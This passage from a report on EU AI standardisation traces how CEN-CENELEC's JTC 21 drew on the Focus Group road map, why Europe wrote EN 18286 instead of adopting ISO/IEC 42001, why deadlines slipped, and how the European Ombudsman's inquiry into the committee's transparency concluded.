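None of the five is a proposal for a European committee, so the omission of the Focus Group's road map is rather odd. A later CEN-CENELEC page credits all three documents. It must date from 2023 or 2024, because it mentions the Commission's request for standards and calls the AI Act "upcoming". A credit that late could have been added only to complete the record, so the committee's own planning papers are better evidence.

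### How JTC 21 used the road map

The strategy section of CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) refers to the road map twice. According to the plan, the committee had drawn up a framework for reaching the objectives "highlighted in the Roadmap Report", and it would use its scope, this framework and the road map to set up its first working groups and choose its standards.

The framework has three blocks (foundational standards, engineering and conformity assessment) under a common heading, ethical and societal aspects. It covers all seven of the Focus Group's priority themes. Ethics is in the heading, engineering has its own block, and the other five are in the engineering block's list of requirements, one of them, "data for AI", under the same name. The explicit citations, rather than this overlap, make the link convincing, because the list has 24 entries, from accuracy to "green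 AI", and almost any road map would match some of them.

JTC 21's scope also fits the road map. The committee adopts international standards where it can, particularly those of SC 42, writes European ones for specifically European needs, and advises other committees on AI. The business plan lists 19 bodies that might need such advice, in fields such as railways, medical equipment and space. Only eight committees had answered the Focus Group's call for use cases in 2019, so advising other committees was likely to take some effort.

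The working groups match the framework less closely. Working Group 2, on operational aspects, is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, although the framework had put risk management under engineering. Working Group 1 is a strategic advisory group that also looks after the inclusion of under-represented groups and consistency between the standards.

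### What the Commission asked for

On 22 May 2023 the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on AI. Legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, so the Commission based the request on its own proposal. In 2025 it replaced the request with one that referred to the adopted Act and focused on high-risk systems.

Until then JTC 21 had largely been free to choose its subjects. After accepting the request, CEN and CENELEC had to deliver specific standards by a set date and report their progress to the Commission every six months. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, counts ten subjects in the request. The table compares them with the road map.

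| Subject requested | Closest match in the road map |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Safety, in part |
| Data governance | Data for AI |
| Record-keeping | Accountability, in part |
| Transparency | Ethics, including the proposed datasheet |
| Human oversight | None of the seven priority themes by name |
| Accuracy | Quality |
| Robustness | Quality and safety |
| Cybersecurity | Security and privacy |
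| Quality management | SC 42's management system standard, as a candidate for adoption |
| Conformity assessment | Discussed at length, as a problem without a general solution |

Some of these matches are loose. Record-keeping, for instance, belongs under accountability only because a log of what an X-ray program did helps establish who is to blame for a missed fracture.

The overlap is also poor evidence that the road map influenced the request. The Commission had already set out most of these subjects in the White Paper, seven months before the road map came out. It then asked for the standards its own law needed. The Focus Group had read the same White Paper, so the two lists were likely to be similar.

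### Why Europe wrote its own quality management standard

The road map advised CEN and CENELEC to consider adopting SC 42's planned management system standard in Europe. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023 as ISO/IEC 42001. Adopting it would have saved JTC 21 much work, and companies that already followed it would have had little to change.

The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could cover Article 17 of the AI Act, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and concluded that it could not. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it gave two reasons: the standard and the Act use "risk" in fundamentally different senses, and their management systems have different objectives. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Act's implementation, had indicated as early as May 2024 that the standard and the Act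 were not fully aligned, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

ISO's management system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, normally on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a company sells a hiring program that sometimes rejects older applicants unfairly. Under ISO's definition, the company might record a risk of losing customers and decide to accept it. Under the Act's definition, the relevant harm is to the applicants, even if no customer notices. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI affects people, but it leaves them much more freedom to set their own objectives than Article 17 of the Act, under which a quality management system must ensure compliance with the law.

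JTC 21 therefore wrote a European standard, EN 18286, which covers how an organisation sets up, runs and maintains a quality management system. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as primarily for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service. ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that develops or uses AI. A hospital that buys an X-ray program would probably find ISO/IEC 42001 more useful, while the program's maker needs EN 18286 if it wants the presumption of conformity. A maker that also sells outside Europe may follow both.

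The draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went out for comment in October 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved the final text in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, which adds that experts from the consumer organisation ANEC had contributed from the beginning. By the end of July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) appeared, EN 18286 had been published as the first standard in support of the Act.

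The reference in the Official Journal followed in October. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the legal act as Implementing Decision 2026/2274 and says the standard applied from 14 October. The Commission announced the reference on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

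EN 18286 is unusual for a harmonised standard because it mostly concerns the company rather than the product. Under the Commission's checklist for assessing such standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company that makes it. The likely explanation is that Article 17 itself regulates the provider's organisation, so a standard supporting it can hardly avoid doing the same. The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 therefore covers a provider's procedures but not the accuracy of its program.

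The road map's specific suggestion was not carried out, but its general rule was followed. JTC 21 had an international standard to start from, the Commission compared it with EU law, and Europe wrote its own text after the standard fell short of the law's requirements.

### The ethics datasheet and digital sovereignty

The datasheet, which was to grade a system's ethical properties the way an energy label grades a refrigerator, would have had trouble meeting the same checklist. A harmonised standard must be clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices, with reproducible tests that show objectively that a product meets the legal requirements. A well-designed datasheet could have reproducible tests, but its grades would show compliance only if the law set a minimum.

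JTC 21's programme does cover some of the datasheet's subject matter. In September 2025 the committee was writing an AI trustworthiness framework and a standard on bias, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Danish Standards presentation to national officials. Methods for measuring bias would be useful with or without letter grades. Publication is harder to carry over, because the datasheet was meant for buyers and the public, while a standard can require a provider to measure bias and keep the result in a file that only an inspector sees.

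The Focus Group had left JTC 21 no agreed position on digital sovereignty. In the business plan, CEN-CENELEC justified separate European standards mainly by European values, ethics and legislation. It came closest to discussing sovereignty when it remarked that Europe's ambition to lead in AI might sometimes justify "a very pro-active standardization agenda", but leadership is a different aim from independence.

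### Missed deadlines

In March 2022 JTC 21 expected to need its standards by the end of 2024, to fit the timetable then foreseen for the AI Act. This was ambitious because the deadline was less than three years away and, according to the plan, a European standard takes three to five years. The committee considered faster kinds of document, such as workshop agreements, which take 12 to 18 months.

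The 2023 request set the deadline for the standards at April 2025, and the 2025 request moved it to August 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply that same month, so companies would have had almost no time to implement the standards.

Danish Standards attributed the delay to three problems. The standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus among so many interests took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The last two problems resulted partly from opening the committee to more people, which critics had long demanded.

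In February 2025 a dozen Commission officials, including some from its Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the drafts and found faults in how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. A year later the Commission was still "concerned by the delay". It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and was not planning to write its own technical rules, or "common specifications", as the Act allows when standards are missing or inadequate.

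CEN and CENELEC shortened their administrative steps and put more resources into the work. Even so, at the end of July 2026, shortly before the new deadline, they had published only one of the five planned foundational standards, EN 18286. The other four cover the trustworthiness framework, risk management, cybersecurity and the framework for conformity assessment.

Slow committee work explains at most part of the delay. EN 18286 took 37 months from the Commission's first request to approval, which is at the fast end of the business plan's range. The deadlines look unrealistic by the standards bodies' own estimates, and the Commission based its first request on a law whose text was still changing. The remaining standards may take longer.

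With Regulation 2026/1744, the legislators also postponed the duties for the uses listed in the Act's annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A second group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, likewise gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. A company selling a hiring program now has nearly 14 months between the citation of EN 18286 and the start of the duty it supports.

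### Who writes the rules, and who may watch

JTC 21's critics worry more about who sits on the committee than about the delays. Around the turn of 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil-society organisation, told the European Commission that private bodies were writing what counts as EU law, with no public minutes and no list of participants. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called transparency a key principle of standards work and said it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it.

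In July 2025, the organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' employers, have consultants name their clients, and make sure that minutes and working documents were published. It also argued that a few large technology companies dominated the committee.

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September. The opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, explains why the composition of a technical committee matters. To protect fundamental rights, CEN and CENELEC have to make discretionary choices about how companies should design high-risk systems. Harmonised standards are voluntary on paper, but following them can in practice be the only way for a company to show that it complies. The letter also cites two rulings of the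 EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that the Commission must subject work on harmonised standards to "detailed monitoring", and in 2024 that these standards "form part of EU law".

CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict disclosure. Working documents should not leave the bodies involved, and the code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another. The online platform where JTC 21 keeps its papers shows only one affiliation for each expert, the national standards body that appointed them. It would not show whether an engineer sent by DIN worked for a university, a small company or an American cloud provider.

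CEN and CENELEC replied that anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national standards body. They added that they had gone further than usual for AI, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness that has about 500 subscribers. These give outsiders some help in following the work, but the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), coordinated by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. The committee has also made most of its choices by the time a draft is open for comment.

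The Commission's defence, signed by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, relied partly on its own supervision. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, explaining the law to the experts but not drafting or voting. The Commission also checks every finished standard before citing it, and the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards.

On industry dominance, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is surprising if large companies dominate the committee, but the figure is hard to interpret. The results are on the closed platform, "independents" could include consultants with industrial clients, and a headcount does not show who has time to draft text and attend every meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory's claim is just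 as hard to check without a public list of affiliations, which would help considerably to settle the argument.

However, civil society is more involved than the critics suggest. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads Working Group 2, where EN 18286 originated. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and the trade unions have led the inclusiveness group since it started in January 2023. EU grants pay for much of this. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but these grants cover their standards work in every field, not only AI. The environmental organisation ECOS seems only to monitor the AI work.

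The Commission rejected the idea of applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that sell AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but not against disclosing them, since a list of who works for whom would not exclude anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that the effect on the standards bodies' business model would need assessing.

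Its stronger legal argument was that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and the Court's 2024 ruling on public access does not cover them. By this reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law in October 2026, but the minutes of the meetings that produced it did not. The European Ombudsman was more cautious in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), which said the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

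On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. But the Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies' procedures more open, and added a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's press announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with that request.
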